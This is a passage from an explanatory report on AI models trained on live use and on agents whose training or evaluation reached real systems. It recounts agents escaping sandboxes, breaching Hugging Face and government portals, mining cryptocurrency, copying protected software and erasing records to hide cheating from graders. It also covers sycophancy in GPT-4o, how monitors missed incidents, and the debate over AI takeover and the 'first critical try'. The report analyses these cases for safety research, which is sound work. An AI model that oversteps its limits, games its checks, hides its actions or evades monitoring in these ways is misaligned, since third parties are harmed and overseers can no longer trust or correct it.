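Even the clarifying questions fit this description less well. Each question may have looked reasonable to the person who received it. Cursor saw the problem only when it looked at the editing rate across many users, so the "bug report" came from Cursor's monitoring rather than from a dissatisfied customer.

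Other failures could produce no report, or one that comes too late. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but has a security hole. The programmer keeps the code and doesn't complain, so the training program will probably count the edit as a success and make similar edits more likely. If an attacker finds the hole three months later, Cursor may have already released more than 400 newer versions of Composer. The victims may be customers of the programmer's company who have never heard of Cursor. Or suppose Composer deletes files that have no backup. The user would notice quickly, but correcting the model would not restore the files.

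The bug-report argument therefore works when the harm is visible, small, quickly reported and reversible. Jackson and colleagues make their claim only for a reward that captures what users want. That condition is the hardest to meet, since a reward hack is by definition a case where the reward fails to do this.

Feedback will also come less often as assistants take on longer jobs. In March 2026, Composer usually received a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. They say this feedback will be clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But an agent can do much more damage in several unsupervised hours than in a few minutes, particularly if it can reach other people's systems.

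### How many people a rare fault reaches

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so even a very rare fault will affect people regularly. Cursor gives no rate for damaging suggestions, but suppose that one request in ten million produces one, such as a line that deletes the wrong records, and that the programmer accepts it without noticing the mistake. That gives

400,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 40 incidents a day

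until Cursor ships a correction. If this takes a week, there will be 280 incidents, and if it takes 30 days, 1,200. Releasing new versions every two hours shortens only the last part of the delay. Someone first has to notice the damage, connect it to Tab and find the cause.

The reward would be no help in finding it. Programmers accepted these suggestions, so under the simple formula each one would earn 0.75.

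Testing before release would probably miss the fault as well. A test with 10,000 requests would have a 0.1% chance of producing a damaging suggestion. For a 95% chance, Cursor would need about 30 million requests. Tab handles that many in less than two hours, but by then the fault would have caused three incidents on average.

A staged release limits the number of people at risk by giving a new version to a small share of users first. The table is based on the assumption that Cursor tries each version on 1% of Tab's requests for five hours before releasing it to everyone.

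| Rate of the fault | Incidents per day with all users | Incidents in the five-hour trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | 83 |
| 1 in 1 million | 400 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 10 million | 40 | 0.08 |

The trial would probably reveal the common fault after 83 incidents instead of thousands. For the rarest fault, it would have only an 8% chance of producing a single incident, and someone would still have to report it. A longer trial would help, but then Cursor could not release several versions a day. A small trial also provides less training data, and Jackson and colleagues say live training needs large batches because user feedback is so noisy. The wide release and frequent updates that make the method effective therefore make it harder to introduce each version cautiously.

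If a fault gets through, the company can roll the model back to an earlier checkpoint. This prevents further harm of that kind, but it doesn't remove the bad code that programmers have already accepted. The learning car's "undo" command had the same limitation.

### When users reward the fault

Users may not object to a fault at all, as OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

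The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI says changes to memory and the training data may also have contributed.

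The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Restoring the old model could not undo any decisions that people had made on the new one's advice.

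This is strong evidence against the idea that real users will expose a model that cheats. User feedback helped OpenAI notice the problem after the release, but earlier ratings and test results had favoured the faulty model. Programmers can judge answers more easily than people who ask for personal advice, because wrong code often fails visibly. But they can still reward an assistant for agreeing with a bad design or for writing code that only looks correct.

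OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the ratings before release rather than live, and the model's weights then stayed fixed until OpenAI replaced it. The company had released only five such major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each release had a definite point at which testers could object, and the expert testers' doubts could have stopped this one, though they didn't. Jackson and colleagues describe no comparable hands-on review in Composer's five-hour cycle, and people would have trouble doing one several times a day.

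OpenAI promised afterwards to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the measurements look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first, so the first people to encounter a fault in those updates would have agreed to test for it.

Some users may even want a system to misbehave. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within 24 hours, after it posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust (BBC, *Tay*). Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users.

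There is little evidence for the common claim that Tay learned racism from the public. Its website said that it got smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. But The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) reports that some of the offensive messages came from users who asked Tay to repeat what they had written, and that Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw. It is therefore unknown whether Tay's weights changed during those hours. Of the three systems, only Cursor's is known to have updated its weights from live use.

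### Who else learns this way

In August 2026, Cursor still said on its product page that it used real interactions to release an improved Composer checkpoint several times a day. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor before releasing the model Grok 4.5 in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two companies were also training a much larger model together.

Most developers update their models far less often. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual practice as training a model and then deploying it in a fixed form, so it learns nothing from use. Many companies collect data from users, but they train on it separately and release the result later. Ronak Malde, the founder of the start-up Trajectory, calls this "pseudo-continual" learning in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026). He says that his company still works this way and that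 a complete system for immediate learning is far off.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of learning in batches. It describes 15 generations of Meta's model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the last eight to the public and compared new models with a baseline in seven-day A/B tests. One of the eight failed to increase engagement, although it had passed Meta's earlier checks. The researchers found user reactions so noisy, even after filtering, that they relied mainly on the judgments of trained annotators. Using these judgments gives Meta more control over what it rewards, but its goal was still engagement, which, like a thumbs-up, can reward a model for pleasing people.

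The evidence for other companies is weaker. Greylock's *RL in Real Life* names Cognition alongside Cursor as an early adopter of this kind of learning for code suggestions, but an investor's description doesn't establish how often Cognition updates its weights. Aigazine reports a weekly cycle of feedback, training and testing for Grok 4.20. If that is accurate, it is faster than most developers' schedules but much slower than Cursor's. GitHub uses reinforcement learning for its Copilot edit suggestions and has shipped several major updates to the model as separate releases.

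On a much smaller scale, *Interactive Training* (2025) describes a research model that imitates a computer's operating system. Its developers collected 746 recordings from users over 14 days and updated the public version as training continued. Most developers have too few users to copy Cursor's method. When RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reproduced the training behind Tab, the team had to use another language model to judge the suggestions, a simulated user of the kind Cursor wanted to avoid.

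Privacy and security are further obstacles. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 start-ups working on some form of learning from use. It argues that companies will need good defences against malicious feedback, and reliable ways to test and reverse updates, before they routinely let deployed models change their weights. Many of the start-ups' systems can store a memory or revise a written instruction instead of changing weights, and a person can read and delete either one.

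There is a good case for keeping training separate from use when a mistake could injure someone. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes an assistant that asks people about their symptoms and recommends non-prescription medicines. Its developers trained it on stored conversations, then compared it with the previous version in a four-week live test. A fault could still have harmed patients during the test, but the developers had a fixed model to examine and compare with the older one.

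## AI agents whose training reached outside computers

Cursor deliberately trains Composer on its users' sessions. Other developers intend to train their agents inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where an agent can run programs without affecting anything else. Some of those agents have still acted on outside computers, whose owners had not agreed to take part in the training.

### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

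ROME is an open-source agent that writes code and carries out other computer tasks. Its makers trained it by reinforcement learning on servers rented from Alibaba Cloud. According to their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from those servers during training. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some looked like attempts to reach internal systems.

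The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The agent had not been asked to do either, and did not need to do so to complete its tasks.

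The only date the makers give is "early one morning," so an exact date in a news report must come from another source. The paper is from December 2025, so the year was probably 2025.

In response, the developers built training tasks with a hidden temptation, such as a code-editing job in which changing a protected system file looks like a convenient shortcut. They paired these tasks with examples of an agent completing them safely.

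ROME's makers attribute the mining to reinforcement learning, but their account doesn't show that mining ever raised the agent's score. The mining could have been a rare accident of exploration. They trained ROME on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks, and something that happens once in 100,000 attempts would happen about ten times in a million.

### How reward reinforced workarounds

OpenAI has published better evidence about the role of reward. In May and June 2026 it began training several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the training environments gave agents no internet access and no permitted way to communicate with each other. The agents found ways around both restrictions. On 12 May one left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May one reached the internet.

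An internal team noticed such behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a resulting outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. They repaired the affected software, which unintentionally erased the messages, and cybersecurity testing resumed.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 explains how training encouraged this. Agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. One agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent searched the machine, gave itself full control of it and changed the time. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original and copied it. Both agents earned a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

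Training can quickly teach an agent to favor workarounds. Suppose that when a tool is broken, an agent can either stop, which earns a reward of 0, or try a workaround, which earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If it succeeds half the time, the workaround earns 0.5 on average. Under one simple learning rule, each update multiplies the odds of the agent trying the workaround by e^0.5, or about 1.65. An agent that starts by trying it 1% of the time will try it 11% of the time after five updates, 60% after ten and 95% after fifteen. Real training mixes many tasks and progresses less smoothly, but it still favors the workaround.

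Workarounds became more common during one of the training runs OpenAI examined. OpenAI says only that reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. This caution is appropriate because a rising rate doesn't establish its cause. OpenAI also explains why it had not simply removed the faulty tasks. Training at this scale involves so many tasks and so much unreliable infrastructure that some tasks will always be impossible to complete as intended. Developers also sometimes want an agent to find an unexpected shortcut.

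Anthropic tested the mechanism more directly in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments in which an agent could earn reward by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the same model did not go nearly as far. This comparison is stronger evidence than a rising curve, though ordinary training contains a much smaller share of faulty environments.

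### The July breach was an evaluation

The best-known incident of this kind, the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, happened during an evaluation rather than during training. In an evaluation, developers measure what a model can do without adjusting its weights. The earlier training still matters because it may have taught the model the habits it showed in the test.

The ExploitGym evaluation asks an agent to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a hidden answer. Starting on 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks got outside the test environment and looked for solutions elsewhere. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also misused the accounts and programs of other companies' customers.

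Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the attack the next day. It stopped the evaluation and locked away the main model responsible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

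No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these may have been impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The explanation of what went wrong in training during May and June therefore comes only from OpenAI.

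### The run that OpenAI stopped in September

The next incident did happen in training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on it at length. An agent had to use a set of biographical clues to find information about a blog post's author. Its designers had given it a stored copy of the web to search and did not intend it to reach the live internet.

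The agent's search tool returned unrelated results. The agent guessed that the task came from a public benchmark, found the benchmark's questions in the stored copy of the web and searched them for the answer. When that failed too, it got outside its environment and reached a chatbot run by another company. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France. After receiving the correct answer, it sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

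A few stray questions do a chatbot's owner little harm. The more serious problem was that OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

Monitoring did detect this incident. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an alert came about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

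OpenAI then found other cases of agents reaching outside services in a similar way. Its monitoring had rated some of them as less serious than expected. When an agent's requests had reached an outside service but hadn't returned the information it was looking for, some alerts had also led to the wrong conclusion that the attempt had failed.

OpenAI added two independent blocking layers and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the reward signal had already penalised the behaviour correctly.

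Reports disagree about when this happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while Business Standard and Mediafax give 20 September. The earlier date is almost certainly a mistake, because The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

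The 11 days must have started when OpenAI stopped the affected run. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to pause training more widely to Friday 25 September, so the general pause lasted only about six days.

The newspaper links the pause to different incidents, in which OpenAI agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI's own report links the pause to the September training run instead. The company had disclosed the government incidents only hours earlier, which probably explains the confusion.

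Some incidents took much longer to discover. On 18 June, an agent looking for information about public spending on medicines entered an Australian government health portal without authorisation and opened some private files. Australian authorities said it did not access anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that.

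By late October this review had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, such as using other people's passwords or getting around paywalls. The review covers activity by OpenAI's models beyond training, so the figure is not a count of training accidents.

### Ignorance or pursuit of reward

These incidents could be unsafe exploration by agents that didn't know what their actions would do. The agents may instead have recognised a limit and crossed it because they expected a reward beyond it, like the cleaning robot at the server-room door.

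ROME's mining fits the first explanation better, because it had no visible connection to any task's reward. Ignorance also played some part in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside testing company's environment had left them connected. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

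Anthropic thinks confusion only partly explains the models' behavior. Its preliminary view is that the models may have interpreted signs that they were on the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. It also found them reckless, meaning willing to do harm to solve a narrow task.

The Hugging Face breach provides the strongest evidence that agents recognised a limit, because OpenAI has published some of their written reasoning. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but gave finding the solution as a reason to continue. In the earlier training run, the agent that copied the original software asked whether this was allowed, then concluded that it only needed to solve the task.

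A model's written reasoning may not show everything that produces its behaviour, but some agents' actions support the same explanation. They tried to alter or erase records to hide their cheating from the automated grader, which would have been pointless if they had treated the cheating as permitted. Other agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and refused to join in, so recognising the limit was well within the model's abilities.

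The Hugging Face agents were still badly wrong about their reward. Most of them already had the correct answer to their task, but they had read a public description of the evaluation and inferred that the answer alone would not earn full marks, so some kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the answer, so the continued attacks earned no extra reward.

September's case is harder to classify. The agent found another way out after being blocked, which looks like deliberate evasion, but an agent may also treat a blocked request as one more broken tool. The published account doesn't establish that anyone had told it to stay off the internet. Training already penalised such behaviour, but that doesn't settle the question either, since the *Pong* agents never completely stopped attempting an action that had always earned them a penalty.

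OpenAI describes an agent that received conflicting instructions when asked to speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The agent got around its restrictions and published the results on GitHub. OpenAI says earlier models would have stopped at such a barrier, but this one often kept trying.

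On balance, the Hugging Face breach and the copied software are best explained as an agent pursuing reward past a recognised limit. It is unclear whether this also explains ROME's behaviour, because its makers have published neither the agent's reasoning nor the rewards it received.

### Why the remedies differ

An agent that doesn't understand its situation needs better information and solvable tasks. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they start, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access". If somebody has misconfigured the network, the claim is false and the agent may doubt everything else it has been told, but the instruction still applies.

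Developers have to change what earns reward when an agent goes past limits it can already state, because giving it better information will not stop it. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task or stopping safely.

The reward for stopping is hard to set. In the earlier example, the workaround was worth 0.5 on average, so a reward of 0.6 would make stopping the better choice. But the agent would then also do better to stop whenever its chance of solving a task honestly was below 60%. Composer's clarifying questions were a similar way of avoiding difficult work. The grader therefore has to determine whether a task is broken, which it can't always do.

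Penalties for workarounds must be large if monitoring misses most of them. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must be more than 5 to outweigh an average gain of 0.5. Even then, undetected workarounds still earn reward, so training can teach an agent to avoid detection. A barrier or alarm becomes less reliable as training continues if the agent can search it for weaknesses, as the *Road Runner* agent did with its Blocker.

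Anthropic faced this problem when it responded to the July incidents. It paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks and built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape them. It modified the version of the classifier used in training so that models would have no incentive to evade it, but hasn't explained how. By 31 August most training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still paused until people could review them, and others until an improved classifier was ready.

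Earlier that year, in February, Anthropic had noticed signs of reward hacking in a model called Mythos Preview, discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. But its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

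A wider review then found more cases. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* summarises a report that Anthropic published on 9 October. One Claude model submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it. In another run, Claude sent the police a tip containing invented information, and the receiving system marked the tip as spam.

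Anthropic responded by restricting live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It is also repairing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions on their tools. Its new detection tools blocked every reported case in tests, but the company already knew about those cases.

### What offline training gives up

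OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement as an "offline world" of indexed and stored web pages, where agents can still use browsers and write code. OpenAI says the agents don't need the live internet for training or for most evaluation.

This is plausible for reading and searching, but many agents also have to act on websites. A stored page can include a restaurant's booking form but not the result of submitting it, so someone has to write the response. ROME's makers did this for an online shop, using real product catalogues and letting the agent search, choose options and place orders. Such a shop gives useful practice, but its layout won't change overnight, and no customer will object to what the agent has done, unless the designers think to include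 these things. As with Composer, the sim-to-real gap is likely to be widest where other people have to respond.

An offline web can also create the conditions that led to the September incident. It contains only saved pages, so some searches that would work on the live internet will fail. Unless designers check that the saved pages contain the answer, or reward the agent for reporting that they don't, the agent will have a reason to look for a way out of the offline web.

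Offline training also does little to test an agent's restraint. An agent that has never contacted an outside system may have learned not to, or it may never have had the opportunity. It may also have learned that its actions have no real consequences, which would be dangerous on the live web. In Anthropic's July incidents, the models had been told their surroundings were simulated.

Developers can test for this with simulated ways out, but Cassano observed that Composer can sometimes recognise a simulation, which suggests that good behaviour there may not carry over. The first convincing test could then come after release, when a mistake would harm customers and website owners. Released models do have more protection. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses with ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym, though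 it calls these experiments preliminary.

Even an offline environment depends on barriers that may fail. OpenAI had kept a few connections for tasks such as recording measurements and checking identities. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had its own agents attack these services and found weaknesses in almost every one. It fixed them and says it found no route that an agent could easily use undetected. METR and Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

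OpenAI intends to keep its most capable models offline during training until its safeguards "justify broader internet access". It has not said what evidence would be enough.

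## The argument that alignment must succeed on the first critical try

When one of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in September 2026, the company could stop the training run, study what had gone wrong and add safeguards. Some researchers argue that nobody will be able to do this after one future failure. In their view, alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend) has to succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first time an AI able to cause an unrecoverable catastrophe operates where it could do so.

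### The argument in three steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) He and his colleague Nate Soares returned to it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in the book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. The argument has three steps:

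1. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and then nobody could try again.
2. All earlier trials must use systems that can't kill everyone, and this difference affects how the systems behave.
3. Trial and error therefore can't correct the decisive error, so alignment must already work when the dangerous system first runs.

Such a system would be a trap for humanity as a whole. If the robot on the landing falls down the stairs, its designers can build another and put up a barrier. Here the designers would be among the victims, so they could not correct the mistake and try again.

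Most of the detail in "AGI Ruin" supports the second step. Yudkowsky points out that engineers can't train a model by letting it take actions that would kill them and then scoring the results. They have to train weaker systems in safe conditions, and the good behaviour then has to carry over to stronger systems in dangerous conditions.

Yudkowsky also expects some problems to appear only in capable systems. One is deception, in which a system behaves well to mislead the people testing it. With little else to go on, he guesses that about half of these problems will first appear after systems have started to deceive. Researchers could try to produce those later problems early, in a laboratory. He accepts that this would help to the extent that they predict the dangerous problems, produce them, and find solutions that still work on the real versions.

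Yudkowsky and Soares compare safe tests of an AI to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Bob may behave well in the town because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job. Developers might instead trick a weak AI into believing it could seize power, but this would test only AIs that people can fool. The dangerous system would have found a real opportunity and would understand it in detail.

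"AGI Ruin" sets a low standard for success. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he doubts that developers can avoid the critical try by building only weak systems, because he expects five others to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer gaining it.

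Even if all three steps are right, the critical try could still succeed. To conclude that it will almost certainly fail, Yudkowsky also needs to show that people can't learn enough beforehand. Most of the dispute is about this additional claim.

### Whether earlier trials can teach enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022) that Yudkowsky often conflates needing to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything about alignment before it. Christiano expects people to learn a lot from experiments and develop alignment through fairly traditional research, even if there is a critical try at the end.

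Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the critical try to the first point, if any, when AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the power to defeat humanity if they tried. He notes that people can learn from failures that don't destroy them, possibly including takeover attempts that they catch.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, replies that he never denied this. He asks whether people can learn enough. One of his examples is Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. NASA had experience with earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but lost contact with this one three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness, which tests on Earth could not reproduce, and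 exploded when the engine restarted.

His other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. France had learned from that war, but in 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French commanders thought possible. By the time France discovered its mistake, it was too late to rebuild its defences.

These examples are good evidence that some experience may not be enough, but they don't show how well lessons from weaker AIs will carry over to stronger ones. People can also succeed on their only try. The Viking 1 lander, another of Yudkowsky's examples, worked on Mars for six years before an error ended its mission. As one reader of the essay points out, Germany also had only one chance to get past the Maginot Line, and it succeeded.

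A reader discussing Yudkowsky's essay quoted Christiano's objection as a misunderstanding. Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism was also under discussion, restated his view there. He accepts that each new level of AI capability brings some risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe, but he expects that preparation with weaker AIs could substantially reduce the total risk. This preparation includes alignment research, strengthening the world's defences and using the weaker AIs to do useful research. He says Yudkowsky often describes how such work could fail without addressing the most plausible reasons to expect it to help.

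Marks is right to call this a quantitative disagreement. Both sides accept that there may be a critical try and that earlier experiments are useful, but they disagree about how much those experiments reduce the risk. Neither side has a measurement that settles the question.

### Whether there is a sharp before and after

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, question whether there will be a single decisive try. They argue that developers make most technologies safe by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems that appear, and that they will have time to do the same with AI.

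They give Microsoft as an example of an intermediate stage, because nobody can easily shut it down but it can't easily take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. People could then observe problems and correct them before any AI was powerful enough to kill everyone. They also point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI did this by patching problems over successive versions, without finding a single solution to alignment.

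*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* makes a similar case. If AI advances continuously, there will probably be more accidents and harmful uses long before a system has the combination of intelligence, misalignment and unmonitored power needed to kill everyone. So people would have more than one chance to get alignment right.

A reply in the discussion of that essay accepts that gradual progress may produce warnings. For example, an AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects more powerful AIs to replace it. But an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new situation. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky adds that the German army also entered France gradually, one battalion at a time, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between the first and the last.

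Gradual progress weakens the second step of the argument because it lets people test systems much closer to the dangerous one, but it doesn't remove the first step. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 shows that developers can learn from recoverable failures, but not whether they could recover from the failure Yudkowsky fears.

Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares' theory is unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. This is a fair criticism of any claim that today's evidence can never count against the theory. It is less damaging to the basic point that an unrecoverable failure allows no retry, which is true by definition. Researchers can already partly test the claim that lessons won't carry over well enough, by checking how often a fix developed for one model still works in the next.

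### When every update is a new try

A critical try is easier to identify when a developer trains a model, tests it and releases it on a particular date. With live learning, there is no single release date. Cursor's coding assistant, for example, gets a new checkpoint about every five hours, and each one is a slightly different policy acting in the world. By the end of a thorough week-long test, the tested version would be about 33 releases out of date.

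Even without live learning, people may disagree about which try is the critical one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests three candidates: the whole process of handing alignment research over to AIs, the first moment when existing AIs could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence those AIs eventually build. A system could also become able to cause a catastrophe without any change to its weights, for instance if its owners gave it control of more computers.

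Frequent updates also have advantages. Each one may change the model very little, staff can watch what happens, and the developer can restore the previous checkpoint. Another commenter proposes that the less a try resembles all previous tries combined, the more it counts as a first try. By that standard, a typical five-hour update barely counts as one.

But small changes can add up. If each update made a system 0.1% more capable on some scale, a year of 1,752 updates would make it nearly six times as capable (1.001¹⁷⁵² ≈ 5.8). If the danger began at a certain level of capability, one of those updates would cross it, and might look just like the ones before.

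A simple sum shows how the risk could accumulate. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a checkpoint every five hours makes 1,752 a year. Suppose each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of an unrecoverable result. (This number is only for illustration, and isn't an estimate of the risk from Cursor or any other product.) The yearly risk is then

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁷⁵² ≈ 16%

At the same rate, the risk reaches about 83% over ten years and approaches certainty if the updates never stop, as it did for the curious agents that keep testing everything. If each year's risk were half the previous year's, the cumulative risk would level off at about 29%. Marks expects only a finite number of risky rounds, ending either in a catastrophe or in AIs that can handle the situation from then on.

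The answer also depends on whether smaller updates are safer. A developer could make the same total change over a year by combining the updates into one a day, each 4.8 times as large.

| How the risk of an update depends on its size | Yearly risk, updates every five hours | Yearly risk, daily updates |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't depend on size | 16% | 3.6% |
| It grows in proportion to size | 16% | 16% |
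| It grows with the square of size | 16% | 57% |

Splitting a large change into many small ones therefore reduces the total risk only if the risk of each update falls faster than its size. This may happen when most failures come from going too far beyond what the last test covered. It's less likely when failures come from mistakes in the update process itself, because a tiny change can still break something essential.

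In November 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander a software update to protect its battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed its antenna. Yudkowsky notes that this destroyed the mechanism for correcting mistakes, so nobody could send another update to fix the error. Rolling back a model similarly depends on the developer still controlling the computers that run it.

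### When the updates share a flaw

The 16% figure assumes that the risks are independent, but successive checkpoints inherit most of their weights and often share the same reward and tests. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that all of this year's checkpoints share a serious flaw, that the flaw gives each one a 1-in-100 chance of disaster, and that there is no risk without it. Each update still has an average risk of 1 in 10,000, but the yearly risk falls to about 1%, because disaster can happen only if the flaw exists.

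In this example, getting through 500 updates without a disaster would be reassuring, because the chance of doing so if the flaw existed would be less than 1%. But Yudkowsky worries most about flaws that cause trouble only once a system is capable enough to take over, and 500 updates without a disaster below that level would be no evidence that such a flaw was absent.

A shared flaw can also greatly increase the risk by defeating several safeguards at once. Suppose one update in 100 would be disastrous without safeguards, testing misses one in ten of those, and monitoring misses one in ten of the ones that get past testing. If the two safeguards fail independently, the risk is again 1 in 10,000 per update. But if the system behaves well whenever it detects that someone is watching, monitoring may miss everything that testing missed. The risk per update then rises to 1 in 1,000, and the yearly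 risk to 83%.

It would take a long time to learn from experience which of these cases was real. Even if the risks were independent and constant, a year without a disaster could not rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk of 1 in 600 per update. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 updates without a disaster, or 17 years.

### OpenAI's long-running model

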